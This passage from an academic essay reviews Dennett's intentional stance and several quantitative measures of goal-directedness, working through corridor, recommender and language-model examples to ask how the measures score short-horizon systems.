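Another complication is that we can put a short horizon into either the desires or the beliefs we ascribe. We could describe a recommender that shows the lurid video as not caring whether the user returns, or as caring but not knowing what the video will do. In the corridor from earlier, the system with γ = 0 and the two-move searcher both go left from cell 1. We could describe the first as wanting only what lies one step away, and the second as wanting the reward of 10 but not knowing that it is within reach. In cell 2, however, the searcher finds the 10 and goes right, while the system with γ = 0 is indifferent. An observer who sees enough situations can therefore use the intentional stance to distinguish a short-horizon objective from a short look-ahead.

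### A thermostat, a recommender and a queen

The thermostat is the hardest case for premise 3. Dennett says it turns off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature, but the rule "on below 20 degrees, off above" is just as short and predicts slightly better. If the radiator is blocked and a window is open, an agent that wanted a warm room would look for another way to warm it, while the thermostat only keeps the boiler on. We could add to the intentional description that the thermostat knows nothing about windows, but after enough such additions the description is only a longer version of the rule.

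Dennett accepts that the thermostat is a "degenerate" case. It has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. He also has it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. As these abilities accumulate, the device suits fewer other jobs, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. In his view, real belief develops by degrees and does not begin at any particular moment.

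Most of the improvements to the thermostat require no foresight, though buying fuel requires some. A thermostat designed to control only the temperature over the next minute could run the boiler, close a window, draw the curtains or ask someone to shut the door, picking whichever will warm the room fastest. No short rule based on temperature predicts its choice, because the choice also depends on the wind, the sun and who is at home. "It wants the room warmer now" predicts the choice fairly well. The intentional stance is useful here because the device has many ways to get its short-term result, even though it looks no further ahead than an ordinary thermostat.

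Recommenders differ in the same way. If a service shows everyone the day's most-watched video, we can predict every choice from that one-line rule without mentioning desires. The click recommender also has a one-line rule, "show the video with the highest estimate", but we need to know the estimates to predict anything from it. An engineer could get them by running the trained network. The rest of us can guess them by asking what the user would click on. We would expect a new parent to see videos about babies' sleep, and a user who has switched to Spanish to see Spanish titles. These predictions depend on assuming that the recommender seeks clicks and is good at getting them.

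Predictions made from the intentional stance will sometimes fail. If a user comments that she will click on anything with a blue picture for the next hour, a rational agent that wanted clicks and understood the comment would show her blue pictures, but a recommender that reads only viewing histories would not. We can say that the recommender didn't know, and this excuse is fair because we can also use it to predict which other information the recommender will ignore. If we had to invent a separate excuse for each failure, that would be a sign that the stance doesn't fit.

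The last test case is a chess program that became well known in philosophy after the designer of a rival program remarked that it thought it should get its queen out early. Dennett liked the example because nothing in the program stated such a rule. The tendency arose from how its many parts worked together. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses the same phrase as an example of a quirk in the thinking of an imaginary woman called Ella.

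The remark that a chess program "wants its queen out" is useful to an opponent, who can prepare to attack the queen, and it is far easier to use than the program's code. Whether it describes a goal depends on how the program responds to obstacles. If the opponent blocks the queen's usual diagonal and the program moves a different pawn to open another path, the remark predicts the new move. If the program only plays a memorised opening, the apparent goal disappears as soon as the position is unfamiliar, much as the digger wasp's apparent purpose does when someone disturbs its routine.

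The queen example shows that the intentional stance can ascribe near-term desires, since bringing the queen out is a near-term result. But the same program also plays to win, and an opponent would use both desires to predict its moves. The click recommender and the thermostat that closes windows support the argument more directly because their aims are all short-term.

### A lectern that wants to stay where it is

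Most of the objections are to Premise 1, and the most common is that it attributes goals too easily. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) has since made the objection more exact. It reports a proof that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though that interpretation may be trivial.

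Dennett replies that this story gives us no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. This is why premise 1 requires the intentional stance to predict better than the alternatives. The same reply applies to Shah's utility function, which assigns 1 to whatever the system was going to do anyway.

Short-sighted systems in very simple surroundings are close to Dennett's lectern, which an intentional description doesn't help us predict. A table with three entries completely describes the corridor system with γ = 0, and "it wants the largest reward within one step" is no shorter. The intentional description becomes useful only when someone moves the rewards, because the same sentence covers every arrangement, while the table needs new entries for each. We should therefore consider the range of situations in which we want to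 predict a short-sighted system before deciding that an intentional description of it is empty.

### Prediction depends on who is predicting

Attributing beliefs and goals to the thermostat may be useful to someone with no mechanical knowledge but useless to an engineer. If usefulness to an observer determined whether the thermostat had a goal, it would have one only for the first person. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this problem by imagining Martians who can predict human beings entirely from physics. To them we would be as simple as thermostats, so it might seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

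Dennett answers that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. A Martian who watches a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors can predict every movement of the broker's fingers. But the Martian has missed a real pattern if it doesn't see that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

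Dennett adds a prediction contest between the Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling hears a woman on the telephone repeat the caller's news that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then hears her ask the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every near-collision on the way, and the Earthling's success would look like magic to him.

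The reply also applies to the click recommender. Someone can predict each choice by running the network, but might not notice that a second network with entirely different weights would choose much the same videos if trained on the same clicks. The telephone example, however, is persuasive in large part because an hour passes between the call and the car's arrival. Traffic and queues could change almost every detail of the journey, and the prediction would still hold because the driver adjusts. A system with a one-step aim has no later steps in which to correct its course, so the evidence for its goal has to come from suitable actions in many different starting situations rather than from persistence through one long episode. That evidence is harder to collect by casual observation, but not much harder for an experimenter who can set up the situations.

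### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block objected that a system could behave sensibly without having any intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, a system can be perfectly predictable from the intentional stance and still have no beliefs or desires, so premise 1 is false.

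One reply is that no such machine could exist. Dennett points out that designers who try to increase a system's range of behaviour by as little as ten percent often find that its internal complexity grows by orders of magnitude. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each turn of a conversation, a lookup table for 20 turns would need to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations. Any real system that behaves flexibly must therefore have some efficient way of producing its behaviour, so Dennett thinks his behavioural test "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

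This reply is weaker for some short-sighted systems. A recommender that responds to ten yes-or-no facts about a user could work from a table of 1,024 rows, which is easy to store. With 30 such facts, the table would need more than a billion rows. The table's size depends on how much the system takes into account, not on how far ahead it looks, so a short horizon does not by itself make a table practical. But many of the simplest short-sighted systems are small enough to replace with a table that behaves identically.

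In those cases, a defender of premise 1 can include further situations, such as a new set of videos, in which the table would fail and the original would not. The same method separates the two noughts-and-crosses programs described earlier. If the table covers every situation that counts, the defender must accept that it has whatever goals the original had. This conclusion is uncomfortable, but it follows from any purely behavioural criterion. Anyone who finds it unacceptable has a reason to look at a system's workings or history as well.

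### How real the patterns are

The replies to Nozick and to the lectern example both require that there be an objective pattern to predict. Dennett explains what this means with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Each shows five black bars, with some proportion of the dots changed at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A pattern is real, in his sense, if some description of the picture is shorter than that. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the shortest code that uses the bars needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. With half of the dots wrong, using the bars no longer shortens the description, so the pattern is gone.

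We can apply the same test to the click recommender with some invented numbers. Suppose it chooses among 1,024 videos, so that recording one choice takes 10 bits. If "it wants a click" and some knowledge of the user narrow the choice to eight equally likely videos, 3 bits are enough. Over a million choices, this reduces the record from 10 million bits to 3 million, plus the little that it takes to state the goal and the user's tastes. The weights of the network would predict every choice exactly, but 100 million weights of 16 bits each take 1.6 billion bits to write down. The short-sighted goal is therefore a real pattern, and the cheaper description until the record runs to more than 500 million choices. (Researchers have since turned comparisons of this general kind into numerical scores for goal-directedness.)

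Dennett also imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer who knows the rule could predict the computer's next move by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who treats the pattern as a chess player only has to think of a good move. This second approach would avoid about as much calculation for a program whose only goal was to capture a piece on its next turn, because a single move in the game can still take a huge number of events in the grid.

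Dennett calls this position mild realism, and it falls between two others he discusses. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain that are much like sentences in an inner language. Richard Rorty treated the patterns as existing only for those who see them. Dennett holds that the patterns exist in behaviour whether or not anyone notices them, and that the machinery inside need not have a matching structure.

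Dennett's realism is mild because two different patterns can be equally real. He imagines that Jones and Brown interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently. Both make money betting on what she will do, although they sometimes bet against each other, and neither finds a way to improve by studying the other's successes. Dennett says that in such a case there is no deeper fact about which of them is right. James McAllister's chapter *Is any pattern nonreal?* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to single out the "real" patterns when any set of data contains so many.

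On this view, a system could be described equally correctly as having a short-sighted goal or a far-sighted one. In the simulations by Ie and colleagues, the recommender that scored only immediate responses still produced better sessions than random choice. Someone who predicted its behaviour by assuming it wanted long sessions would therefore probably do better than chance, and would have found a real but noisy pattern. Assuming that it wants an immediate response predicts its behaviour better, so the two descriptions are not tied here. If they did equally well in every relevant situation, mild realism would imply that there is no fact about how far ahead the system aims. Dennett would add that the tie is itself an objective fact about the system.

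### What language models want

Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of what it does. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to a puzzle about new names. If a language model only passes on the meaning of human writing, as a photocopier does, it is hard to see how a name it has just invented could refer to anything. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain how the name refers, and an interpretationist can grant them to the model if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view even very simple creatures can have such attitudes.

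Saying that a language model wants to predict the next token is almost no help in working out what it will write. This is an obvious desire to attribute to the model, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) observes that training gives a model no goal beyond predicting the next word. But it implies only that the model will write something likely, and we have to work out what is likely by other means. Like the thermostat's desire for 20 degrees, it only restates the design.

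The intentional stance predicts a language model's behaviour less well if we attribute a longer-horizon goal to it. A model that wanted to predict as many future tokens as possible correctly, and that was writing the text itself, would have a reason to make the text easy to predict, perhaps by repeating one word for ever. It would be making its own predictions come true, like a forecaster who causes a bank to fail by announcing that it will. Ordinary models given part of a letter mostly write more of the letter instead.

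We usually predict how a language model will continue a text by thinking about the person who seems to be writing it. If a letter complains about a broken kettle, we expect the next sentences to ask for a refund, because the writer would want one. *Language Models as Agent Models* argues that models sometimes do something similar, forming partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The desire we use to predict the letter belongs to the imagined customer. It lasts as long as the letter does, and a different document would involve a different desire. It seems more accurate to say that the model is good at continuing text by people who want things than to say, as an interpretationist could, that the model itself briefly wants a refund.

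Chatbots are better candidates for having desires of their own, because they behave more uniformly from one conversation to the next. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, starts from human conversation, where we ask questions because we want to know something and think the other person may know it. He then asks what beliefs and desires, if any, lie behind a chatbot's replies. One possibility is a wish to answer the user's question. Assuming this wish lets us predict far more than assuming a wish to produce a likely token, since it covers questions on any subject and in any wording. The wish also extends beyond the next token, because an answer may take several hundred tokens to complete, but it could still end with the reply.

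Horizons become longer again when developers build a language model into a larger program. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which keep a record of their observations and use a language model to decide what to do. One such agent, in a simulation by Park and colleagues, started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It also considered its goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. The paper calls this agent "ripe for interpretationist analysis". The party is far off compared with the next token, so the same kind of model can support either a short-sighted or a far-sighted interpretation, depending on the program around it.

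Interpretationism also faces opposition. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. An interpretationist would still ask whether desires explain how a model acts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that give words their literal meaning. Even if they are right about language, a system could still have simpler desires. The click recommender, for example, can want a click without meaning anything by the video it shows.

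## Measures of goal-directedness and how they score short-horizon systems

Several researchers have made Dennett's test quantitative by calculating how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal than by assuming a fixed rule or pure chance. Each had to decide what pursuing a goal looks like, and that decision largely determines how a short-sighted system scores, although measuring horizons was not their main purpose. The corridor system with γ = 0 is a good test case. It goes left from cell 1 for the reward of 1, goes right from cell 3 for the reward of 10, and has no preference in cell 2.

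### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining what a system does. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent has a goal and mostly does whatever serves it best. The observer starts with even odds and updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over every goal under consideration. D is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over every rule. Agents can make mistakes in this calculation, which averages over all possible error rates because the observer doesn't know how reliable the system is.

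Orseau and colleagues tested whether a system's moves in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons were better explained by treating it as an agent or as a device. They modelled devices as choosing each move from the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move, and agents as having the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The test classified a system that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, because its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. It also classified a system as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Systems that ran in circles or followed the walls were classified as devices. After 100 random moves, the probability that the system was a device was 92%, though neither kind of explanation predicted the moves well.

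The general theory allows any discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and the description of the experiments doesn't give the value used. Any value above 0 would have produced the same results, because an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and nothing otherwise, which makes the shortest path its best policy. At γ = 0, however, all moves are equally good until the balloon is one step away. The agent would wander until it happened to come next to its balloon, and the observer would probably classify it as a device.

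In the corridor, the short-sighted system has a better chance of being classed as an agent. Suppose an observer watches ten runs from cell 1, where the system always goes left, and ten from cell 3, where it always goes right. The devices are rules that assign a move to each cell, and the only goal considered is the corridor's actual rewards. If the observer models agents with a discount factor of γ = 0, all 20 moves serve the goal and P(agent) is 85%. If the observer models them with γ = 0.9, the ten moves from cell 1 look like mistakes and P(agent) falls to about 1 in 32,000. The results differ only because the observer assumed a different γ.

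The goal explanation does better than the rules at γ = 0 because it covers both cells. After learning from one cell that the system reliably achieves its goal, the observer can expect the same in the other, but has to learn a device's habit separately in each cell. With runs from cell 1 alone, the two explanations do equally well, and P(agent) stays at exactly 50% however many runs the observer watches.

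A far-sighted model can also fit these moves if it has a different goal. An agent with γ = 0.9 that values both ends of the corridor equally goes to the nearer one, because a reward of 1 is worth only 0.81 if it comes two steps later. If the observer models every agent with γ = 0.9 but gives this goal the same weight as the actual rewards, P(agent) rises back to about 74%. The observer then classifies the system as an agent, but mistakes it for a far-sighted one with a different goal.

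None of this depends on whether the system looks ahead internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can choose good moves without searching through possible continuations, but it is still a strong candidate for the intentional stance because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case.

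### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying a system as either an agent or a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a utility function improves predictions of a policy compared with chance.

MEG starts by deriving the behaviour that a utility function U predicts. A goal-directed system may be incompetent, so MEG covers every level of expected utility the system could reach. For each level, it uses the policy that reaches it with the most randomness (the "maximum entropy"), which assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how rational the system is. At β = 0 the system chooses at random,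 at a large positive β it almost always picks the best action, and at a large negative β it almost always picks the worst.

The second step is to find which of these noisy policies best predicts the policy π that we are measuring, and to subtract what chance would achieve:

MEG(π) = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here p ranges over the noisy policies for U, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces, and the logarithms are natural.

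MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting at chance gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

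### Scoring the corridor

We treat the corridor system's first move from cell 1 as the only decision and assume that it would act well afterwards. We can score "always go left" against the immediate reward or the long-run return at γ = 0.9.

| Utility | Left | Right | MEG of always going left | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Long-run return | 1 | 8.1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

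The system gets the top score for the immediate reward, as expected. It also gets the top score for the long-run return, even though it always makes the worse choice, because a large negative β predicts that choice perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point this out. They measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and reliably doing badly is as unlikely to be an accident as reliably doing well.

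A suggested remedy is to make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random choice. Going left earns an immediate reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for a random move, so the score for immediate reward stays positive. Going left also has a long-run return of 1, but a random first move would return (1 + 8.1)/2 = 4.55 on average, so the score for long-run return becomes −0.69. The signed variant is clearly the better choice for a question about horizons.

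But you can't tell from the sign exactly how short the horizon is. At γ = 0.3, going right from cell 1 is worth 0.9, so always going left still scores +0.69, as it does for every γ below about 0.32. In cell 3, going right is best at any γ, so the score is +0.69 for both the immediate reward and the long-run return.

Testing the system in more situations separates the two goals further. If runs start in cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability, the γ = 0 system still scores 0.69 per move for the immediate reward. No single β can predict both of its moves from the long-run return, because it makes the worse move for that return in cell 1 (left) and the better one in cell 3 (right). With the best-fitting β, the system scores 0.14 for the long-run return, or −0.14 in the signed variant.

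Cell 2 creates a different problem, because the short-term goal favours neither move there and so can't help us predict what the system does. If runs start equally often in all three cells, the γ = 0 system scores only 0.46 per move for that goal, while a system with γ = 0.9 scores 0.69 for the long-run return. The lower score doesn't mean the short-sighted system pursues its goal less consistently. In a corridor with 100 inner cells and rewards only at the ends, its average would fall to about 0.014. A short-horizon system therefore scores well only if most of its choices affect its goal within its horizon. The click recommender meets this condition, since every video it shows may get a click. In the earlier example, assuming it aims for clicks narrowed 1,024 videos to eight, which corresponds to a score of about log 128 = 4.85 per choice.

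For runs of many steps, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Unmodified, it tests for a goal that extends to the end of the run. To test for a one-step goal, we have to treat each step as a separate problem. Total scores also favour long runs. A patient system makes three moves from cell 1 to cell 4 and can score up to 3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.08, while the short-sighted system's run ends after one move. To compare them fairly, we have to use scores per decision.

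When a system's utility function is unknown, the algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, where the system had to reach a goal region. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, an optimal policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. The search can therefore attribute to a system a nearer and narrower goal than the one its designers rewarded.

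### Why a high near-term score does not show a short horizon

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that is relevant to short-sighted systems. Let S be a set of near outcomes and T a set of later ones, and suppose that once we know S, also knowing the system's decision doesn't help us predict T. Then the system's goal-directedness score is at least as high for S as for T, provided that we allow every possible utility function over each.

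The proof converts any far-off goal into a near one. Suppose a utility function U_T over later outcomes predicts the system well. Give each near outcome s the average utility of what follows it:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_T(t)

Because S screens off T from the policy, the probabilities P(t | s) do not depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so the two functions lead to the same predictions and the same score. The best utility function over S therefore scores at least as high as U_T, and may score higher.

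In the corridor, a patient system that always goes right from cell 1 scores 0.69 for the long-run return. Its first move determines only whether it is next in cell 0 or cell 2, and what happens later depends only on that. By the formula, being in cell 0 is worth 1 and being in cell 2 is worth 8.1, so the system also scores 0.69 for the one-step goal of being in cell 2. Someone who measured only near outcomes would conclude that its goal was to be in cell 2, and would have no evidence that it was aiming for cell 4.

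MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we need not look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness, since a system directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow. A high score for tomorrow therefore can't show that the system is directed only at tomorrow. But if no utility function over tomorrow's outcomes predicts the system's behaviour better than chance, no utility function over next week's outcomes will either.

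The theorem is about outcomes in general, and the near *reward* can still score badly. For example, the patient system's signed score for the immediate reward is −0.69. The screening condition can also fail if the description of tomorrow is incomplete. Suppose a recommender schedules an email that will bring a user back next week. Tomorrow's clicks do not screen off next week's visit, because the email affects the visit by another route. The condition holds if the description of tomorrow includes the scheduled email.

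An experimenter could test whether cell 2 is the patient system's true goal by removing the reward from cell 4 and seeing whether the system still goes to cell 2. MEG by itself covers only behaviour in the situations that a system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could distinguish true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour, as in earlier work by Zachary Kenton and others, who define agents as systems that adapt when the consequences of their actions change.

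### Policies drawn at random

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy is the kind that pursuing a goal tends to produce. They describe three ways to draw policies at random. Uniform policy sampling picks an arbitrary action in every state. Uniform reward sampling gives every state, or every move between states, a random reward, and then picks a near-optimal policy for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but leaves most rewards at about zero. Xu and Rivera expect this last method to produce "far-sighted" policies, since a system must plan over many steps to reach a rare reward.

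A policy's goal-directedness G is how much more likely it is under one of these methods than under a less goal-directed one. For example:

G(π) = P(π | reward sampling) / P(π | policy sampling)

A score of 1 means the policy is no more typical of reward-seeking systems than of random ones. Counting all the policies is usually impossible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and calculate G from its output.

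They also argue that myopic policies will tend to score low. Suppose a policy is myopic in state s, where it takes the action a with the highest immediate reward. If a is also optimal, its reward must be very high. Many other policies also take a in s and are optimal there. The policy is therefore one of many that reward sampling might have picked, so its probability is low.

This argument considers only one state, while G scores a complete policy. Imagine three rooms, each with a door to a red hall and a door to a blue hall, where the run ends. The sampler gives each hall a random reward. The hall with the higher reward is the better choice from every room, so reward sampling produces only "always red" and "always blue", each with probability 1/2. Under policy sampling, each has probability 1/8, which gives G = 4. Considering only the first room makes "always red" seem to be one of many,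 because four of the eight possible policies choose red there. A score of 4 is the highest available here, and a system with γ = 0 can get it, because no choice matters beyond the next step.

Myopic policies score low in some environments, and the corridor example shows why. The sampler draws the rewards in cells 0 and 4 independently from −1 to 1, all other rewards are zero, and ties are broken at random. The table shows G for each of the eight policies, written as the moves in cells 1, 2 and 3.

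| Policy | G, sampling at γ = 0 | G, sampling at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LLL or RRR | 1 | 2.81 |
| RLL or RRL | 1 | 1 |
| LLR or LRR | 1 | 0.19 |
| LRL or RLR | 1 | 0 |

With the original rewards of 1 and 10, the short-sighted system follows LLR or LRR. When the sampler uses γ = 0.9, this behaviour scores 0.19, well below a typical random policy, while the patient policy RRR scores 2.81. When the sampler uses γ = 0, all eight policies score exactly 1. The low score for myopia therefore comes from the sampler's discount factor. Sparse rewards strengthen the effect because they leave a system with γ = 0 indifferent in most states, so its behaviour there looks random.

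Xu and Rivera used a discount factor of γ = 0.9 in their experiments on small artificial environments and γ = 0.99 in a simulated taxi task. They report preliminary evidence that coherent policies pursue long-term reward when the discount factor is high enough. But they produced the goal-directed examples by solving for long-term reward, so this result is close to what they assumed and is not independent evidence that short-sighted systems lack goals.

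In the small environments, the classifiers could partly distinguish reward-seeking policies from random ones by how rarely a policy stayed in the same state and how many other states it could reach. In the taxi task, Xu and Rivera disrupted some trained policies so that they got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera considered this a failed test and suspected that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays in the same state.

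They also tested the idea on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies on the prediction error for every token, and others on the error for only one or ten random tokens per passage, as a stand-in for sparse rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell these apart on a new dataset. However, scoring fewer tokens doesn't delay any reward. Each scored token still tests a single prediction, so the experiment varies how densely the model was trained and not how far ahead it looks.

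### Goals that are shorter than policies

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a definition of goal-directedness based on description length. For a given utility function and model of the world, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy in question, then subtracts the length of the description of the utility function and the model. The policy's score is the largest difference that any such pair achieves. Xu and Rivera explain that AIXI, a perfectly rational theoretical agent, scores infinity and a random policy scores about zero. No short goal accounts for a random policy, even though the policy itself may have a long description.

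This definition does not favour distant goals. The corridor system scores about zero because its three-line table is as short as any description of its goal. The click recommender could score highly because "get a click from this user" is brief, while any program that does it equally well probably has to contain a lot of knowledge about people's tastes. But we have to treat each visit as a separate run. Under the definition, a policy's performance is its expected utility from the start of a run, so if a run covered several visits, only the first reward would count at γ = 0. A program that made one good recommendation and then showed videos at random would do just as well as the recommender.

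The definition is much harder to use than MEG because it requires a search through all utility functions and all programs. Its advantage is that it penalises complex goals, which guards against made-up utility functions that fit any behaviour. MEG avoids these by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal.

### Effort and ability in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a given goal:

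GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average total reward, R₀ is what random actions would earn, and R* is the most that a system with the same abilities could earn. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and a negative score means it does worse than random.

In the corridor, random moves from cell 1 reach cell 4 a quarter of the time and earn 3.25 on average. Assuming the γ = 0 system can walk to cell 4, it scores (1 − 3.25)/(10 − 3.25) = −1/3 for the total reward. For the reward of its first move alone, it scores (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. So the measure, like signed MEG, gives opposite results for the two goals.

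Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to pick two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate R*, the researchers first asked the model only for the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

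No model used its abilities fully on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

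The models skimped on early work that would have helped later, which looks a little like short-sightedness. In another task, they had to plan two towers of equal height and then build them despite random disruptions. The two leading models built as well as they did when building was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether the models are less impatient when a subtask comes at the end. They ruled out text length as the cause, but other explanations remain. Developers may have trained the models to be brief or to finish quickly, and the measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt.

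The method also assumes that the model understands how the subtasks fit together; otherwise, a failure to plan would count as a lack of effort. The two-move searcher described earlier is an example. It can step right from cell 1 when asked, and it walks to cell 4 when it starts in cell 2. Tests of those two abilities would suggest that it could reach the reward of 10 from cell 1. When it went left instead, it would score −1/3, the same as the system that gives no weight to the larger reward. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' transcripts for such problems and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach.

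More recent work relies less on a single score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* changes the agent's environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals, including instrumental goals, which the agent needs to reach on the way to another goal. The agent handled instrumental goals well, as it did changes that left the difficulty the same, but harder tasks and irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. Handling instrumental goals well is better evidence of a longer horizon than a high score on a one-step task, because an instrumental goal is useful only for what comes after it.

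*Agency from a causal perspective*, part of a series of essays on the Alignment Forum, suggests that an agent is more coherent the more similar its goals are from one decision to the next. It describes content recommenders as somewhat goal-directed even though they show no drive to preserve themselves. A system with γ = 0 could be coherent or incoherent on this test. Its goal changes with every decision if the seventh aims at "the seventh click" and the eighth at "the eighth click", but stays the same if both aim at "the next click".

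### What depends on the observer

That ambiguity illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. Besides granularity, they also see two cases as problems for MEG. One is the maze without cheese. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Random behaviour is then as good as optimal behaviour, so MEG does not seem to show whether the mouse wants the black hole, though they allow that this depends on how the observer models the case.

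MEG gives a score of 0 in both cases, which seems right. If every action leads to the same expected utility, the only noisy policy is the random one, and the utility function predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the maximum score in the maze without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and when every action does equally well, no behaviour is evidence of wanting the result. The γ = 0 system in cell 2 scores 0 for the same reason.

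The example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese poses a more serious problem. The first mouse's best action depends on what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do. MEG does not account for this regress, and methods that handle it quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer can still hold the second mouse's behaviour fixed and measure the first against it, but the score then applies only when the first mouse faces that opponent. Short-sighted systems are easier to measure here because looking further ahead adds to the calculation.

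Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to detect it. This is a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier read activations, which are a different kind of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may explain the failure.

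Drawing on research into how animals learn, they suggest that goal-directed behaviour may result from a local process that improves each step in turn, which would not guarantee optimal behaviour over the whole run. This is a good objection to any measure that compares a system only with the long-run optimum, as Xu and Rivera's does when it samples policies at γ = 0.9. It has less force against MEG, which allows for any level of competence and can take the outcome of the next step as its target.

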